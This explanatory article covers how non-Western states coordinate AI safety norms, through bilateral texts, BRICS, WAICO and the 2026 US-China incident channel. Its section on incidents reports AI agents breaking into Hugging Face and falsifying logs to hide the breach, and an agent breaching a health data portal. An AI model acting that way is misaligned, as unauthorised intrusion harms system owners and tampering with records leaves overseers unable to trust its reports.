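# How non-Western states coordinate AI safety norms: two-party declarations, informal coalitions and rival blocs

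## What counts as coordinating AI safety norms, and which states are meant

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test, release or control artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that the systems do not cause serious harm. Governments coordinate such norms when they agree on an expectation and write it into a joint text, from a one-page declaration to a treaty. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. Since then, many states outside the West have signed AI texts with single partners, in loose groups such as BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and later members) and, in July 2026, as parties to a treaty setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Others have joined a US-led supply-chain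 initiative. It is hard to judge how much the signatories agree on safety, partly because they differ so much from one another and partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "safety".

### The states and their labels

"Non-Western" here means a state outside North America, Europe's Western alliances, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are named separately because authors classify them differently. The definition is geographical, so a non-Western state may side with any bloc or with none. For example, in November 2026 ten governments signed a declaration under Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on trusted supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the ten included India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

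WAICO's founders are just as mixed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union, while Russia is under European sanctions.

"Global South", the usual diplomatic term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, raises a different problem because it can group China with countries that have no frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the most capable level. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. It puts China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, with more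 than 6,200 companies. China has frontier developers, while Laos, another founder of WAICO, has none. A rule that developers must test their models before release would constrain companies in Hangzhou and Beijing but place almost no burden on Laos. Laos probably cares more about whether it can get a good model and whether its government can check the models it imports.

The states without frontier developers also do not simply follow China, which has them. Basu (2026) argued in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended Chinese seminars, but had not backed the institutions that Beijing proposed. That judgement is now partly out of date. Two months later, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, and there were 38 founders by November, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Basu also wrote that many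 of these governments will consider China's state-centred view of AI while also seeing value in human rights safeguards. This may well still hold, since joining an organisation does not settle which they prefer. It is therefore usually safer to name the states than to use either label.

### What "safety" covers

Some of the confusion over "safety" comes from translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) separates the two for engineers by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. His example is the UK government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change of mission that all but disappears in Chinese, where both names normally use the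 same word. He proposes a different word, *anbao*, for security. Georgetown University's translators faced the same ambiguity in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft from TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI. They had to explain in a footnote that *anquan* in the title could mean either "safety" or "security".

The Chinese usage of "security" is also broader than Zhao's engineering sense. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, uses it to include content security, or control over what a model may say. So a government that signs a text on AI "safety" may have any of several worries in mind.

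Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop, and misuse means that people use a system for attacks or weapons. Chinese officials use this language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, quotes Xi's call in July 2026 to "ensure that AI is always under human control". It also quotes a September 2026 statement by TC260 that AI's self-accelerating development might outpace people's ability to anticipate and control it. These statements are good evidence that the concern has reached official speech, but MIRI chose them because they were encouraging, so they are weaker evidence of how highly officials rank it.

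Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, ranked six AI risks in an article that HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarised. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and attack the political system. The other five, in order, were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of human control over AI was not one of the six headings.

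Rules that companies must follow reflect the same priority. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025), a research group, examined a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two returned only statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures.

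**Fair access.** Coordination can also aim to prevent exclusion from AI. US-led restrictions have kept some advanced technology from China. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security and said that no single nation should dominate AI. Chen's fourth risk is the same complaint. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026 lists supply cut-offs caused by export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. States with few chips and no large models have a similar worry, which diplomats call the AI divide.

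Observers disagree about whether Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the China Media Project that the party used to mean mostly ideological and content security by the term but had begun to include catastrophic risks. Colville considers talk of convergence premature, because every model legally launched in China must still pass the regulator's political tests. The two are largely looking at different documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework covers loss of control and weapons misuse alongside content control. But they also noted that the framework is not binding, and that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. On that evidence, the newer concerns entered Chinese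 guidance well before they carried much weight in Chinese law, and a foreign government negotiating with Beijing would want to know whether the concerns it hears reflect guidance or law.

A joint text can satisfy all of these readings. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the aim of WAICO's founding agreement as ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". A government that fears runaway systems can take "safe" to mean human control, while a security ministry can take the same word, presumably *anquan* in the Chinese version, to include protection from hostile content and foreign intrusion. A government short of computing power can rely on "beneficial" and "fair". Nobody has to give anything up to sign, which helps to recruit members, but no one could later show from that phrase alone that a member had broken the agreement.

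### Norms, standards and legal obligations

A norm does not have to be written down. A technical standard is a written specification, usually from a standards body, that is precise enough that two people checking the same product would reach the same answer. A legal obligation is a duty under domestic law or a treaty, and breaching it has legal consequences.

China's domestic practice shows how guidance can become a standard, and a standard an obligation. TC260 often starts with guidance. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes a May 2026 guideline that creates no new rules and only collects existing law and common industry practice. Standards may follow. Sheehan and Singer recount that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards that would carry out its safety framework only four months after the framework's first version in September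 2024, and that some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. A standard becomes an obligation when a regulator makes it a condition of launching a product, as China's internet regulator does with generative AI.

The corresponding step between states is ratification. A state that signs a treaty normally announces an intention, and is bound only after it has ratified or accepted the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. Russia's government accepted it later that month, as Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Each of the other founders also has to ratify or accept it.

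### Pairs, groups and blocs

A *bilateral* text has two parties. France and China issued one on AI governance in May 2024, listed in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A *multilateral* text, such as the WAICO agreement, sets common terms for three or more parties.

An *informal coalition* is a group of states that meets regularly and issues joint texts without a founding treaty or a body that can bind its members. Examples are BRICS and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair. Basu puts the Group's membership at eighty countries and UN entities. Capacity-building means providing training, computing power, models or money to states that lack them.

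The members of a *bloc* align with one another, and membership either rules out joining a rival group or brings a penalty from that group. None of the WAICO founders that AsiaOne and Xinhua name signed the Pax Silica declaration, but this does not establish that the two groups are rival blocs. The two reports name only about a third of the 38 founders, and states can stay out of a group for reasons other than a rival's displeasure. China's foreign ministry also says that it welcomes more WAICO members. Evidence for a bloc would be a case where a state wanted to join both groups and one of them made it choose.

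### Four steps of depth

The depth of a commitment is how much the signatories take on. The scale has four steps, illustrated below with invented clauses. All the clauses address the same danger, so they differ only in what they require of the signatories.

| Step | Invented clause |
|---|---|
| 1. Common wording | "The Parties agree that humans should keep control of advanced AI systems." |
| 2. Exchange of information | "Each Party shall notify the others within three days if an AI system on its territory escapes its operator's control." |
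| 3. Common tests or standards | "Each Party shall require developers to run the shutdown test in Annex A before they release a model." |
| 4. Checked obligations | "Inspectors from the Secretariat may repeat the Annex A test on any released model and shall publish each failure." |

Each text gets the grade of its most demanding safety clause. A promise to "explore" exchanges or common tests counts as step 1, because a state can fulfil it by holding a meeting. Capacity-building alone does not raise the grade either, because a government can pay for a data centre abroad without asking anyone to test a model.

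Depth is separate from legal force. The phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" is graded at step 1 even though it appears in a treaty, and two safety institutes could reach step 3 with a memorandum that no court would enforce. The grade also doesn't measure compliance, which needs separate evidence.

### A short chronology

- **November 2023:** Governments at the Bletchley summit, including those of the United States and China, sign a declaration on AI safety.
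- **May 2024:** France and China issue their joint declaration on AI governance.
- **May 2024:** The second AI summit produces the Seoul Declaration.
- **July 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China sponsored.
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **November 2024:** Xi and US President Joe Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
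- **February 2025:** The Paris AI Action Summit ends with a declaration.
- **April 2025:** BRICS foreign ministers issue a declaration that ITU lists among AI initiatives.
- **July 2025:** China releases a global action plan, with the full text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and proposes WAICO.
- **September 2025:** China backs the UN's new AI panel and dialogue, while a US official rejects "centralized control", as the newsletter AI Safety in China reports.
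- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI summit in New Delhi.
- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine states sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- **14 September 2026:** TC260 releases version 3.0 of its framework, a day before the foreign ministry's call for global governance in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).
- **6 November 2026:** China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

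## Why states choose agreements of two or of many

Most of the world's treaties are bilateral, and one likely reason is that two governments can fit the terms to each other. But every pact takes up diplomats and lawyers, and if each pair of states in a group signs its own, the number of pacts grows roughly with the square of the membership, because *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A group of 11 needs 55. WAICO's 38 founders share a single agreement, but they would have needed 703 to exchange the same promises in pairs. Judged by that work alone, pairs look like a poor choice for any group larger than four or five.

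### Transaction costs and compliance costs

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* treats the choice as a trade-off between transaction costs and compliance costs. Transaction costs are the costs of drafting, negotiating and safeguarding an agreement, including later monitoring and disputes. They favour a single treaty, since one negotiation among 100 states takes far less work than 4,950 negotiations in pairs. Compliance costs are what a state gives up by keeping the agreement, and they differ from state to state. A treaty with uniform terms has to offer enough to win over its most reluctant member, so all the others receive more than they needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus.

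Suppose a founder wants three states to adopt a testing rule that would cost them 1, 2 and 9, and each negotiation costs 3. Under a uniform treaty, the founder must pay every state 9, for a total of 30 including the negotiation. Three separate pacts cost 21. The cheapest way to get all three states is to combine a treaty that pays the first two 2 each with a side deal that brings the third state's payment to 9, for a total of 19. Including the third state accounts for 12 of that total, so a founder who values its compliance at less than 12 should leave it out.

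The example also shows why the figure of 703 overstates the work of negotiating in pairs. The founder makes one offer to each state, and the other states need no agreements among themselves, so one founder among 38 states would need 37 deals. Templates reduce the work further. Thompson and Verdier report that most investor countries start from a model text, and that governments have concluded more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties. A government could likewise start from a standard AI memorandum.

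To tailor terms to each partner, the founder must know what compliance would cost that partner. Otherwise, every partner has a reason to claim a high cost, and the founder ends up compensating each one at the highest rate in many separate negotiations. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a uniform treaty works better in that case. This may apply to AI, because outsiders would struggle to estimate how much a release test would cost another country's developers.

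Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, found that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons combined a general treaty, side deals with some states and the exclusion of others. Under the treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states give up the right to build nuclear weapons. Mexico, Senegal and other states with little to lose ratified it quickly without a side deal. South Korea needed one. When it planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to cut off supplies to a reactor under construction and promised to keep its military presence in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty.

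Verdier also tested the argument on the ratification dates of 157 countries. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar countries without one, while a superpower's defence guarantee raised the rate by 71 percent. The second figure excludes guarantees under the Rio Pact, an inter-American defence treaty. Its members were slow to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this. He also counts NATO's guarantee as bilateral, although it comes from a collective treaty. His results are therefore better evidence that extra inducements led hesitant states to ratify than that those inducements had to be bilateral.

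Thompson and Verdier extended the argument to four other regimes. Investment treaties are easy to negotiate but have a large member surplus, and they are bilateral. Human rights agreements are the reverse, and they are broad multilateral treaties with shallow terms. Trade and climate agreements are hard to negotiate and have a large member surplus, and they mix the two forms. The four cases fit the theory well, but Thompson and Verdier assigned the ratings themselves, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* compared trade with double taxation, where about 2,000 bilateral treaties apply, and found the two regimes quite similar at the bargaining stage. A treaty's final form may therefore obscure how governments reached it.

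A powerful state may also prefer bilateral agreements because it can press partners one at a time, whereas developing countries can resist better when they negotiate as a group. Thompson and Verdier accept that power matters but point out that strong states often choose multilateral treaties. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice* (De Bièvre and van Ommeren, 2021) traces the choice in trade to companies, some of which profit from separate markets and so want bilateral deals. Blum (2008) argues in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* that the preference often comes from political or bureaucratic instinct rather than informed comparison. If she is right, a foreign ministry's habits could predict the form of its AI agreements as well as any cost model.

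### Agreements that no third party enforces

Thompson and Verdier assume that a state keeps its promise once it accepts an offer. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) does not make this assumption. No third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. Barrett found that such treaties can achieve little when many states share the resource.

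In a linear model with 11 identical states, each state decides whether to restrain its AI developers. Restraint lowers that state's payoff by *c* = 10 and gives every state, itself included, a safety benefit of *b* = 3. A state acting alone would lose 10 and gain 3, so none does. If all 11 act, each gains 33 and loses 10, for a net gain of 23.

Now suppose *k* states form a coalition that acts only when its members gain as a group. A member that shows restraint loses *c* = 10 and gives every state, itself included, *b* = 3, so the coalition acts only if *kb* is greater than *c*. Three members together gain 9 from each act of restraint, which is too little, but four gain 12. When all four show restraint, each member gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2, while each outsider gains 12 and loses nothing.

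The coalition stays at four members. If one left, the other three would stop restraining their developers, and the departing state's gain would fall from 2 to 0. If an outsider joined, its gain would fall from 12 to 5. Together, the 11 states gain 92 out of a possible 253.

A higher benefit from restraint makes the shortfall worse, as the table shows with the cost held at 10.

| Benefit to each state (*b*) | Stable coalition | Net gain per member | Total gain | Total gain if all 11 act |
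|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 92 | 253 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 112 | 616 |

Every state joins when there is hardly anything to gain. When *b* is 6, two states are enough to make action worthwhile, so the other nine can rely on them. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a paper for a 1999 colloquium, Barrett gives a related reason for this pattern. Large gains from cooperation call for stiff penalties against free riders, but states often won't impose them because doing so hurts the punisher too.

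One objection is that governments meet repeatedly, and in a repeated game patient players can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Barrett answers that after someone cheats, the others may prefer to negotiate a new deal rather than carry out the threat. With three or more players, this can make full cooperation impossible. Hovi, Ward and Grundig (2015), in *Hope or Despair*, reviewed the climate models and found that the standard view was still that coalitions would be small, but that more recent models allowed for larger ones. The figure of four therefore depends on the assumptions, but the incentive to stay outside while others contribute is harder to remove.

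The assumption of identical states is the least realistic one for AI. Kolstad (2014) let countries differ in size and found that size did not change the incentive to join, but did change how much the coalition achieved. AI is a more extreme case, because many states have no frontier developer to restrain. (Companies would need different assumptions again, since they compete for customers.)

Suppose only two of the 11 states have frontier developers. If both restrain them, each gains 6 but gives up 10, a net loss of 4, so they won't do it even jointly. The other nine would gain 6 each, or 54 in total. They could compensate the two for their combined loss of 8 and still be far ahead. So a coalition of states without frontier developers can still matter if it pays, buys or refuses to buy. Its members' promises of restraint add nothing, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. Each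 of the nine would also prefer the other eight to pay.

### Benefits that members can withhold

A safer world benefits both members and outsiders, but members can keep training or computing power to themselves. Suppose membership in the 11-state example also brings computing power worth *m*. A state that joins a coalition already acting gives up 10 and gains 3 in safety, a net loss of 7 before counting the computing power. If *m* is more than 7, all 11 states join.

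However, somebody has to supply the computing power. A founder that gave 7 to each of the other ten states would give up 70 and gain only 23 from full cooperation. The giver therefore has to give up much less than the receiver gains. Training courses and access to an existing model may meet that condition. Scarce chips are less likely to, because the giver could use them itself. Barrett makes a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Payments helped bring in poor countries, but the problem then became how to make rich countries pay.

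The Montreal Protocol also used a penalty, a ban on trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside the treaty. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because members feared that production would move to non-members. Under such sanctions, a state prefers to join once enough others have, so the early members matter most. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) used simulations to study when a climate club of this general kind might form and grow.

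An inducement is weaker when a state can turn to a second supplier. Verdier describes how the exporters of nuclear fuel and technology stopped coordinating in the late 1970s, and their group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. The Cold War and other conditions also changed in those years, so the breakdown in coordination may not explain the whole drop. Still, a state that can buy a reactor elsewhere plausibly has less reason to accept inspections. An AI coalition has the added problem that its members can't withhold open-weight models that are already public, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

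The benefit must also depend on meeting the safety duty. If a state receives computing power for signing an agreement that requires no tests, membership will grow without any increase in restraint. Anyone who judges a coalition by its size can easily miss this.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest participant

In the linear model, every act of restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. Greenhouse gas reductions work roughly like this, because the climate responds to total emissions. Other shared goods depend on the best single effort, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine and publishes the formula. Still others depend on the weakest participant, as when a disease survives in one country and can spread back to the rest.

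The incentives change in the weakest-participant case. Suppose restraining its developers still costs each state 10, but each gains 15 if every state does so and nothing if even one refuses. A state that expects all the others to act nets 5 by acting and 0 by refusing, so it gains nothing by free riding. But a state that acts while another refuses loses 10. All acting and none acting are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether governments trust what they hear about one another. Inspections help a great deal here, but they can't sustain the agreement if refusing also brings a commercial or military lead worth more than 5.

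Frontier AI risk spans more than one of these cases. Safety research is mostly a best-effort good, provided that whoever makes a discovery shares it. Preventing accidents depends more on everyone's total effort. If two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. Making one developer perfectly safe cuts that to 10 percent, so partial coalitions are worth having. Preventing deliberate misuse depends more on the weakest participant, because an attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can look for a model with fewer.

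A coalition with few frontier developers could still do or fund useful research. It could reduce the risk of accidents to the extent that developers on its territory contribute to that risk. A coalition that included only one of China and the United States would leave a large gap in protection against misuse, however many other states joined. States without frontier developers can also be the weakest participants, for instance if criminals run an open-weight model in an unsupervised data centre. Helping those states with supervision would improve everyone's safety more than adding their signatures to a common text.

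### Breadth against depth

A text that every state can accept may require very little of any of them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) shifted attention from why states want multilateral cooperation to how founders supply it, through the standards they set for admission and the order and pace at which they admit candidates. The order can greatly affect how deep the agreement goes. Suppose five states would accept at most steps 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the four-step scale of depth. If all five have to agree on the first text, it stays at step 1. If the first three write it, they can reach step 3 and admit the others only when those are ready to accept it. The founders also have to protect the text afterwards, because new members with a vote could weaken it.

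Barrett favours a "broad but shallow" treaty where the total cost of providing the good falls as more states take part, as with cutting emissions. In the 11-state example, if every state made 40 percent of the full effort, they would gain about 101 in total, compared with 92 from the four-member coalition. This assumes that all 11 stay in, which is more plausible when the treaty requires less, and that a partial effort brings a partial benefit. A half-finished safeguard may bring almost no benefit if attackers can get round it.

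Thompson and Verdier note that the conflict between breadth and depth largely disappears when members can have different duties. A treaty could require release tests only from states with frontier developers, and incident reports from the rest. Climate negotiators tried something similar by exempting developing countries from emission limits. As a result, China had no binding target, although it was by then one of the two largest emitters.

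Compliance rates are a poor measure of an agreement's depth. Barrett observes that states comply with most of their treaties, perhaps because governments care about their reputation for keeping promises, or perhaps because they mostly sign promises they would have kept anyway. A perfect record under a step 1 text is therefore weak evidence of cooperation.

### The case for informal bodies

Governments often choose not to write a treaty. *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces the G7 to a 1975 summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, and credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining "minilateralism" in 1992. Informal groupings like the G7 are old, but there are now far more of them.

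An informal body is quick to set up because no parliament has to ratify anything. Governments can revise its texts at the next meeting, which is useful when the technology changes faster than a treaty could. They also keep control of sensitive information because no independent secretariat collects it. Rivals may find it easier to sit in a group that cannot outvote them. These features probably appeal to states that want a say on AI but do not yet know what they will need from it.

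The same features also have drawbacks. A body without permanent staff has nobody to check whether members kept the previous year's promises, and members can ignore a non-binding text without breaking any law. Weaker states may lose most from this, since they can't hold a powerful partner to its word. Informality saves time at the start, but members may lose that time later by reopening the same questions at every summit.

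Informal cooperation can still be deep when something outside the group punishes bad conduct. Under the gold standard, as Verdier recounts, central bank governors met when they felt the need, and much of the discipline came from financial markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which has fought money laundering since 1989, has no founding treaty, yet its members assess one another's laws. It also publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks treat those countries with more caution. An informal AI group would need comparable outside pressure, such as buyers who refuse untested models.

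### Predictions the evidence can test

These arguments lead to expectations that could turn out wrong, and each one needs a result that would count against it.

1. If governments choose pairs in order to fit the terms, a state's bilateral AI texts should differ from partner to partner in what they require or provide. Near-identical texts would suggest that it wanted the diplomatic occasion, or had a cheap template.
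2. Safety commitments should become shallower as membership grows, unless members have different duties. A large group with uniform common tests would be strong evidence against this.
3. States without frontier developers should join where members receive training or computing power that outsiders cannot get, and should be less willing to accept conditions when a rival supplier offers the same. If they join just as readily where outsiders get the same help, the inducement is not what attracts them.
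4. States with frontier developers face the highest compliance costs, so they should obtain special terms or stay outside any agreement with demanding safety duties. If they accept such duties on the same terms as everyone else, the cost model is missing something.
5. Informal groups should produce texts sooner than treaty bodies but rarely get past exchanges of information. A group that reached common tests without any outside pressure would contradict this.
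6. If governments believe that one lax developer could endanger everyone, the deepest clauses should appear between the states that have frontier developers, even when those states are rivals. If the deepest clauses appear only among allies, shared fear is probably doing less than existing trust.

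## Bilateral declarations and working arrangements

If governments believe that one lax developer could endanger everyone, the United States and China have the strongest reasons to make demanding promises to each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is more specific than a joint promise of safe and responsible AI. But the published terms did not specify what would count as an incident or who would answer a call. Over the next two months, the leaders discussed AI again and American officials made several announcements, but very little was put in writing.

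### From a state visit to a text

Bilateral AI texts often start with a planned leaders' visit, which gives ministries a deadline for finding clauses that both leaders can announce at the end of it. Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September set that deadline for the US–China agreement. Officials had started work before he arrived. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid" exchanges between the two countries' teams during trade consultations.

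The leaders then announced a package. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the dialogue and the incident channel, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* described them as part of an eight-point consensus from a summit that also produced a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts. A package can make an AI clause easier to agree on, since neither leader has to defend it on its own, but it also exposes the clause to problems elsewhere in the relationship.

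Other governments use visits similarly. France and China issued their declaration on AI governance in May 2024 while Xi was in Paris. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's official visit to China, according to The Astana Times. Kazakhstan has also proposed a Kazakhstan–China Digital Bridge.

After the visit, officials may turn the leaders' statements into duties through a dialogue, a memorandum or a working group. Progress can easily stop at this stage because, although the visit forced both governments to agree on wording, nothing similar forces them to decide which ministry will run the arrangement, who will staff it and when it must be running.

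### Two accounts of one agreement

Washington and Beijing published the September terms separately, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Only the White House wording allows for a meeting before November. In both versions, the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Both also refer to a "next" exchange, so officials apparently counted an earlier one, perhaps the trade teams' talks or the summit itself.

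The difference in names could cause more trouble. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, telling reporters that it "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese text kept "AI". Both governments seem to mean AI in general, but if an official later read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense, the channel would exclude most AI accidents to date.

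### What a warning would involve

The published wording commits the two governments only to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and who was at each end of the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as his examples of possible incidents.

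The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had narrower ideas of what the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice would greatly affect how often the two countries used the channel. An agent that broke into a Chinese website but did no damage would trigger a warning under Triolo's version, but probably not under Chan's.

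Such accidents have already happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the US developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

If a similar agent run by an American company got into a Chinese hospital network, the company would have to notice the intrusion and tell Washington. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials in Washington would then have to judge whether the incident met the agreed threshold and contact the right office in Beijing. He thought this would probably require dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, added that both leaders should quickly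 be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not launched a deliberate attack. If Beijing initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at, say, 20 percent, a bare assurance that the intrusion was an accident should not change that figure, because an attacker would send the same message.

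Suppose the warning comes with the company's logs, and that a real accident always produces convincing logs while an attacker can forge convincing ones half the time. After reading them, Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack to about 11 percent. If an attacker could forge them only one time in ten, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. The channel is therefore much more useful if both sides agree beforehand on evidence that is difficult to fake. The Hugging Face case is discouraging because the agents themselves had tampered with the records. A company may also object to a rival government reading its logs, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

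The dialogue is at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth because the governments can fulfil it by holding a meeting. The channel barely reaches step 2, exchange of information, because each government has to provide somebody to receive warnings but neither has promised to send any.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Shortly before the deadline, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that Washington expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would put the dialogue firmly at step 2 and could prepare the way for common tests. However, this was an American expectation, and neither government had included it in the September wording.

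Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

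The leaders exchanged views on AI in November, which is arguably all the September text required. It is much less clear that officials held a separate session of the dialogue. Xinhua did not mention one in its account of the meeting, and neither did Trump or Bessent in their reported remarks afterwards.

Trade talks have produced more visible results than the AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after a summit in May, had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November. An agricultural working group was to follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This comparison should not count too heavily against the AI dialogue, because the board took about six months to meet and officials may have talked about AI without announcing it. But outsiders cannot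 yet credit any result to the dialogue.

### Promises about weapons

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second statement is narrower and could leave a small drone strike to a machine, which the first might not allow. Under either, the governments would still have to settle how much a human has to do. For example, they would have to decide whether approving a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each attack, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

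The agreement also did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry referred to human control of AI in general, without mentioning limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The leaders may well have reached an understanding and preferred to keep its terms private, but until Beijing describes it in similar words, the public has only the American account.

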